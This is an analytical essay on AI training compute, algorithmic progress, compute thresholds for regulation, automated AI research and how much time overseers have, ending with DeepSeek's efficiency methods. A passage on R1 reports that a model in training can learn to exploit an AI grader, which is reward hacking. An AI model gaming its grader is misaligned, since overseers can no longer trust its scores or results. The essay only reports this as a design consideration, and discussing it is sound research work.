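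The word "most" allows exceptions, which may include Anthropic's best models. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and after the disclosure halved an estimate of the number of chips involved. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, the disclosure is weaker evidence about the models that used the most compute.

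Reinforcement learning helps explain how models could improve so much without much larger training runs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on Kaplan's article, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. So most of that improvement probably came after pre-training.

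None of this means that Anthropic was short of compute. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $190 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $310 million at the September 2026 rent of $3.28, under the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The higher figure is about 3% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026. That spending, as You found, was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

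Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast allows for progress to continue, though much more slowly, when training compute stays flat. If research compute still grows fourfold each year, their numbers imply a time horizon that doubles about every 14 months, half as fast as when both grow.

Kaplan's disclosure gives only an upper limit on training compute, so it cannot show whether compute was flat. If the previous year's models used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the 2026 models used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, training compute would have quadrupled without exceeding the limit.

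### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 3 to 60 times a year.

The lowest figure comes from an earlier paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred 3.5 from time horizons, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37. The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 tests. Researchers can use the scale to compare models that have no tests in common, and so follow progress over a longer period.

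*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, the analysis selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their training compute over time.

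| Source | Gain per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper by Ho and others | about 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5 times | Time horizons, including post-training |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6 times | Capability across many tests |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Matching an existing level, 2023 to 2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to improve their long chains of thought, arrived only in 2024, so a study of pre-training up to 2023 leaves out their gains. Earlier gains were also uneven. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a very large improvement to the switch to the transformer in 2017 and 2018, and another to a 2022 correction in how developers balanced model size against training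 data.

The compute needed to catch up with the frontier can also fall faster than the best methods improve. Suppose one company reaches a certain capability with a wasteful run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, when the best methods of the time needed only 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A year later, another company reaches the same level with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The compute needed to catch up has fallen by a factor of 20, but the best methods have improved only by a factor of 5. The remaining factor of 4 comes from avoiding the first company's waste.

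This seems to have happened in MIRI's data. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 accounted for most of the result. Their developers are widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader expected that excluding those models would give an estimate similar to earlier ones.

How much a technique improves training efficiency can also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP 4 times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only in small experiments would see a 10% gain and miss most of its value.

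Many of these estimates depend on outsiders' guesses about training compute, which Kaplan says have been too high for Claude. Suppose researchers believe that the compute needed for some capability fell by a factor of 36 in two years, or 6 per year. If the later model used only a quarter of the compute they assumed, the true factor is 144, or 12 per year. If they also overestimated the earlier model's compute by the same factor, the two errors cancel out.

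The figures from 3 to 6 are better for predicting how fast the leading companies would advance if their compute stopped growing. MIRI's range, despite the objection, is more relevant to how soon other developers could match what the leaders have already done.

### If compute stopped growing

With compute growing 4 times a year and algorithms 6 times, algorithms contribute 0.78 of the 1.38 orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year. If compute froze and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the remaining pace would be

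0.78 ÷ 1.38 = 56%

A twelve-month oversight window would then last about 21 months. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, progress would continue at 44% of its pace. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for around 60% or 80% of AI progress, which suggests that a freeze might have even less effect at first.

But freezing all compute would also freeze research compute. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's second equation, algorithms would then keep improving for a while, but more and more slowly. How quickly they slowed would depend on β. The last three rows of this table use β = 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

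| Hypothetical case | Growth of effective compute over the year | Share of the original pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 24 times | 100% |
| Compute freezes, algorithms unaffected | 6 times | 56% |
| Compute freezes, algorithmic progress runs at half speed | 2.4 times | 28% |
| Compute freezes, β = 1, first year | 2.8 times | 32% |
| Same, second year | 1.6 times | 16% |
| Same, third year | 1.4 times | 10% |

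A long freeze would therefore give overseers much more time than you would expect from the 56% figure, provided experiments are the bottleneck. If AI researchers can find better algorithms without more experiments, the second row's estimate of progress could even be too low.

A limit on the size of training runs would slow AI progress less than a freeze would. Companies could use the saved compute for experiments, and the resulting algorithms would make each permitted run more powerful.

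### What capability trends in 2026 say about the forecast

Nobody can yet test the forecast's main prediction, because OpenAI's compute growth was not expected to slow until about 2028. The trends up to 2026 do provide evidence about its starting assumption, that time horizons grow at a constant rate as long as compute does.

That rate had already changed by the time the forecast appeared. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

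*METR Time Horizons* argues that a sudden switch to a better kind of training could temporarily speed up progress without disproving its link to compute. It predicts that growth, then about tenfold a year, will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small part of their compute, but not once it used a large part.

There was little sign of that slowdown by September 2026. The top score on the index rose from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, the 12-point rise in ten months means the time horizon doubled about every four months.

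However, the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, which alone is consistent with doubling times from about three and a half months to six and a half, the slowest of which is close to the old seven-month trend.

METR is also running out of tasks hard enough for its direct measurements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. The forecast's week-long and month-long tasks are far beyond that limit.

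Evidence from inside the companies points to faster progress. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI models' ability to predict text from the company's codebase has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More training compute, better algorithms or both could have caused this.

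Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI labour after accounting for growth in research compute. If that is right, compute would still set much of the pace, and a slowdown in 2028 could still cause long delays. If AI labour instead produced most of the acceleration, the forecast's assumption, which leaves out labour, is already failing.

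The forecast's dates now look less reliable than its warning about slower compute growth. Time horizons have probably grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend the forecast started from, so the milestones could arrive earlier than it projected, even if the later compute slowdown has the predicted effect.

### What this means for compute thresholds

Some laws and proposed treaties use training compute to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate. This is practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, while dangerous abilities may become clear only afterwards. But a per-model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier.

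A lower threshold would cover more of them. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> because it could impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) says leading models use roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, about 100 times the cutoff. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10 times the cutoff, according to Kaplan's figures. The cutoff is therefore closer to the frontier than the article suggests, though it could still affect many developers well behind the frontier.

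Any fixed threshold also becomes out of date as algorithms improve. This table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Operations needed after one year | Months until 10<sup>25</sup> is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 |
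| 60 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 |

Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but they would then regulate more and more small developers, many of whom would be training harmless models.

The problem is worse for a treaty that has to detect secret projects. At 30% utilisation, about 10,700 H100 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, drawing roughly 11 megawatts, not counting cooling. Performing 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 1,070 chips and one megawatt, and inspectors could much more easily overlook a site of that size.

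backslashN saw this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, called Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the advances would help the very projects that inspectors cannot see. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

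Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match it, and more to match its successors. Compute monitoring would then stay useful for a while, but if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold each year, matching Claude Fable 5.0 would take only about 10<sup>25</sup> operations after another 15 months.

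Regulators could instead base rules on a company's total compute or on what its models can do. Either kind of rule would cover Anthropic, however small its training runs were. A rule based on total compute would miss a developer who used a thousand chips to reproduce last year's best model, and a rule based on capabilities would work only if regulators knew the model existed.

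## Whether limited research compute can hold back automated AI research

A shortage of compute slows AI research only if researchers cannot compensate for it in other ways. One substitute is more research labour, and AI may soon supply far more of it than any company could hire. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them, whereas leading developers now employ thousands. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

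Researchers disagree about how much such a workforce could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. It might set off a software-only singularity, in which progress accelerates without more chips. Chan and colleagues call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. Or the automated researchers might have ideas much faster than they could test them, and end up waiting for experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the argument that labour can replace compute if researchers design their experiments more carefully, run only the most informative ones, or try ideas on small models first. Skeptics reply that someone eventually has to test each idea in an experiment that needs a lot of compute. The same evidence bears on the scarcity claim, because it suggests how much choosing experiments carefully could achieve.

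### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe this kind of tradeoff with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*R* = [*a* × *E*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup> + (1 − *a*) × *L*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>

*R* is research output, *E* is research compute and *L* is research labour, human or AI. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one limits output. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *E*<sup>*a*</sup> × *L*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.

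Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and a developer starts with one unit of each. AI then multiplies the labour by ten while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output is

(0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √10)<sup>2</sup> = 4.3

With an elasticity of 0.5, it is

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.8

In the second case, more labour shrinks only the last term. Even with unlimited labour, output can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. With an elasticity near zero, output depends entirely on the scarcer input, so extra labour adds nothing.

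| Elasticity | Output with 2 times the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Doubling labour produces only slightly more output at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5. A company could therefore see a substantial speedup from its first AI researchers and still be close to a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the weight of compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would be 5 times the original output if that weight were one fifth, and 1.5 times if it were two thirds.

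Research output then determines how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu's equation for this is equivalent to the one in the 2025 forecast of compute slowdowns, with *R* in place of research compute:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

As before, *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, λ reflects how much extra research helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, better algorithms also increase *L*, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on σ:

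- If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when λ is greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, the requirement is stricter, and (1 − *a*) × λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. So in their model, an elasticity below 1 practically rules out an explosion with a fixed stock of chips.

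### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. A company minimizing its research costs will use more compute per researcher when salaries rise relative to the price of compute. If salaries double relative to that price, the company will use four times as much compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, salaries from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from GPU rents adjusted for performance. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

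The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that salaries fell as a share of their spending.

But a researcher may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. If both grow fourfold, the company can run only as many of these experiments as before. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and for the final training run by the same factor.

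In this version σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and frontier experiments perfect complements. The result changes so much because the relevant price rose instead of falling. If the price of an operation halves while frontier training runs grow tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute even though the price of frontier experiments rose faster than salaries, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments.

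Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two results. The baseline uses better data, but accounting for training compute changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. The second version depends heavily on the assumed ratio of one third, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI suggests a very different ratio, with over nine times as much spent on compute outside the final training runs as on the runs themselves. An incorrect ratio would not bias the elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

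Whether limited compute holds back automated research depends mainly on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research might improve this. If experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier training run reliably predicted its results, a developer could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this does not affect whether an intelligence explosion is possible. An advantage that kept growing as AI researchers became better at extrapolating would have the same effect as a growing supply of compute.

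A company could answer much of this question by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their results. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but admit that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. At even lower cost, the company could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

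### Returns to research effort

Even if AI labour can replace experiments, progress will slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce. Economists compare the two effects using the returns to research effort, *r*, which equals λ ÷ β. Each doubling of cumulative research effort leads to *r* doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the effort makes algorithms 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates because this gain is larger than the doubling of effort that produced it. If *r* is 0.8, algorithms become only 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows.

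Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from three subfields of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and an oversight window that now lasts a year would shrink to the same length.

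These estimates are uncertain, and others are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess and gives a range of 1.07 to 3.21 for the highest figure, which comes from language models. The 2025 forecast of compute slowdowns used 0.95 for OpenAI, with research compute as the only input.

The assumption that nothing else limits progress is also strong. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and accept that an explosion is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Time could also be a limit, because a training run can take three months or more and a larger workforce cannot simply make it finish sooner. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after pre-training, or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how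 much either method can achieve.

### Compute for experiments, AI researchers and training

An automated laboratory needs compute for three purposes, and a shortage has a different effect on each.

| Use of compute | What the developer gets | Effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Tests of new ideas | Untested ideas pile up |
| Inference | AI researchers | Fewer of them, or less thinking time for each |
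| Training | The next model | Better algorithms take longer to produce better AI researchers |

Automated AI researchers need the same chips as experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If experiments are the bottleneck, a developer that keeps moving chips from experiments to running models will eventually slow its own research.

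Tadepalli's model is about inference compute. It separates two ways better AI helps research. Capability gains let AI do a larger share of research tasks, while efficiency gains get more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do. The model also counts better quality on the same task as an efficiency gain.

An explosion in AI progress requires AI to become more efficient and to expand the share of tasks it can do fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but that share grows too slowly, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If it learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work.

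Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizons and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. Tadepalli measured efficiency mainly by the fall in inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test, combined with estimates of progress in training. The returns were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1, so efficiency, which barely does, is the more likely bottleneck.

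An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations when inputs were varied across the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even where both conditions hold.

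Cunningham and colleagues calculated how useful AI has to be for the feedback to sustain itself. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year, which makes the returns to research equal to 1. Past data suggest that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the feedback, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point. They roughly estimated that the increase had been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points would less than double productivity, so progress would still depend on more compute and staff.

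They also saw signs that the 9% was rising, and a rise of two thirds would reach the threshold. But an acceleration might not last. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, especially where it can easily check its results, as when making a model run faster. Once those parts of the system are efficient, the others limit further gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason, and a spurt would be hard to tell from the beginning of an explosion.

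### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a real company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models but METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

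METR compared growth on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

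The estimate of roughly a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where a model can easily check its answers. Cunningham and colleagues would expect a spurt on these tasks, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli's figure for AI's share, which also accounts for growth in research compute, is less than half. METR's figure would mean that AI labour has already substituted for a good deal of compute, while Tadepalli's would mean that much of the speedup came from buying more chips.

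Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking which is closer. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on the elasticity. METR quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

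METR's staff did not fully agree about the speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that "most" of those who worked on the assessment judged it to be about twofold. Staff had also disagreed in July, when Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

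Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require much more than doubling research labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, with equal weights. Some progress comes from training compute, which AI researchers don't contribute to, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. With fixed research compute, labour would have to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

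The labour needed depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With fixed compute and equal weights, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 4.7 times the labour at an elasticity of 2 and 6.3 times at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, no amount of labour is enough, because the rate of improvement cannot exceed twice the original. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, METR's estimate is therefore some evidence that labour and compute are not strong complements. The estimate would still be compatible with an elasticity of 0.5 if compute had a weight of only one fifth, because four times the labour would then be enough.

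The assessment also shows how long people can take to recognise a sign of danger. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the earlier sustained rate of progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that judgment almost four months after 15 July. In the hypothetical case with a twelve-month oversight window, a delay that long would exceed the spare time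 by two months.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

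Their main forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

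They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speedup from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

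The last forecast moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Agreement between the methods counts for less because most of them use data from the same company and all of them extend a short recent trend. Such a trend shows little sign of an approaching ceiling. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal, quadrupling labour with compute fixed raises output by 60%, but increasing labour from four to a hundred times its original level raises output by only another 24%. The forecasts are strong evidence that research has sped up, but weaker evidence that it will continue to accelerate if compute doesn't grow.

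### What the elasticity means for the oversight window

The elasticity determines both how much AI labour would shorten the oversight window and how much of that time a higher price of compute could restore. Suppose the window is twelve months at today's pace and better algorithms account for 56% of progress, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that AI then provides ten times as much research labour, training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms improve in proportion to research output, and the developer doesn't spend more when prices rise.

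| Elasticity | Window with 10 times the labour (months) | Same, and experiments cost twice as much | Same, and all research compute costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Near 0 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

If experiments alone become more expensive, the developer runs half as many and keeps all of its AI researchers. With an elasticity of 2, the researchers make up for most of the lost experiments, and overseers gain about two weeks. With an elasticity of 0.5, overseers gain four months.

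An ordinary rise in chip rents that halved the number of experiments a developer could run would also halve its number of AI researchers, because both run on the same chips. If AI does nearly all of the research, output then falls by half whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, and overseers gain three months even at an elasticity of 2. Higher compute prices can therefore slow research a great deal even when labour easily replaces experiments, as long as the labour also runs on chips.

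However, the gain may not last. If the elasticity and the returns to research are both above 1, better algorithms soon let the remaining chips run as many AI researchers as before, so the price rise causes only a one-off delay. With 100 times the labour and an elasticity of 2, the window is only three weeks. Doubling the price of experiments would add about a day, and doubling the price of all research compute would add less than three weeks. At an elasticity of 0.5, either increase would add more than four months.

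## DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity makes developers more selective

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls have left Chinese developers with less compute for a reason unrelated to how they do research, which makes the controls a natural experiment. If a shortage of compute makes developers more selective or more careful, the effect should be visible at Chinese companies.

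DeepSeek is the best-known case. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, and *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (Ball, 2025) called it the first model to publicly match o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek had reported that the model R1 was built from cost less than $6 million to train. Its papers are good evidence that a developer with limited chips can become very efficient, and they contain some signs of selectivity. But there is no good evidence that the chip shortage made DeepSeek more cautious about what its models could do.

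### The chips DeepSeek had

The controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the main chips for training large models. The Diplomat (2025) judged that the controls had seriously hampered Chinese work on such models. But DeepSeek had acquired a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the restrictions, according to The Wire China. It could also buy the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with the first rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The United States banned its export to China a year later. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had used gaps and delays in the rules to get the chips it needed.

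DeepSeek had less compute than OpenAI or Google, but far more than a university. Part of its problem was slow connections between chips rather than too little processing power. We can't tell from this case what a much more severe shortage would do.

### How V3 and R1 saved compute

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a language model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company made V3 cheap to train and run.

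V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Most of the parameters belong to "experts", which are small networks inside the larger one. In each layer that has experts, a router scores 256 of them for each token and sends the token to the 8 with the highest scores. V3 therefore does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a model of the same size would do if it used every parameter. The saving is smaller when compared with a model that performs as well as V3, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would probably perform better.

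If the router kept picking the same few experts, the chips that hold the others would sit idle. DeepSeek's software prevents this by slightly lowering the score of any expert with too much work and raising the score of any with too little.

V3 also compresses its attention memory. As a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token to avoid recomputing it, and in a long text this data can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter list of numbers for each token and reconstructs the full data from it. This reduces the memory needed by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the same memory can hold the data for up to 15 times as much text. Most of the benefit comes when the model is running, including during reinforcement learning, when it has to write a huge number of practice answers.

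Lower-precision arithmetic saves compute during training. Developers commonly use 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent only a few distinct values, so when a group of numbers shares one scale, a single very large number can make the smaller ones round to nearly zero. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and added up the results at higher precision. It first tested this method on two smaller models, where the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

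The method most closely linked to the export controls deals with the slow connections between chips. V3's experts sit on many different chips, and moving data between them took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that both happened at once, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. They would have had less reason to do this if the connections had been faster.

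For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and science. The usual method needs a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek left out the second model and instead had the first write 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm then compared each answer's score with the group's average. Simple rules scored the answers where possible, for example by checking a final number or running a program. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek did not use an AI model to grade these problems because the model in training can learn to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader takes a lot of compute.

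### What the reported cost leaves out

DeepSeek calculated its costs by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, all stages | 147,000 | $294,000 |
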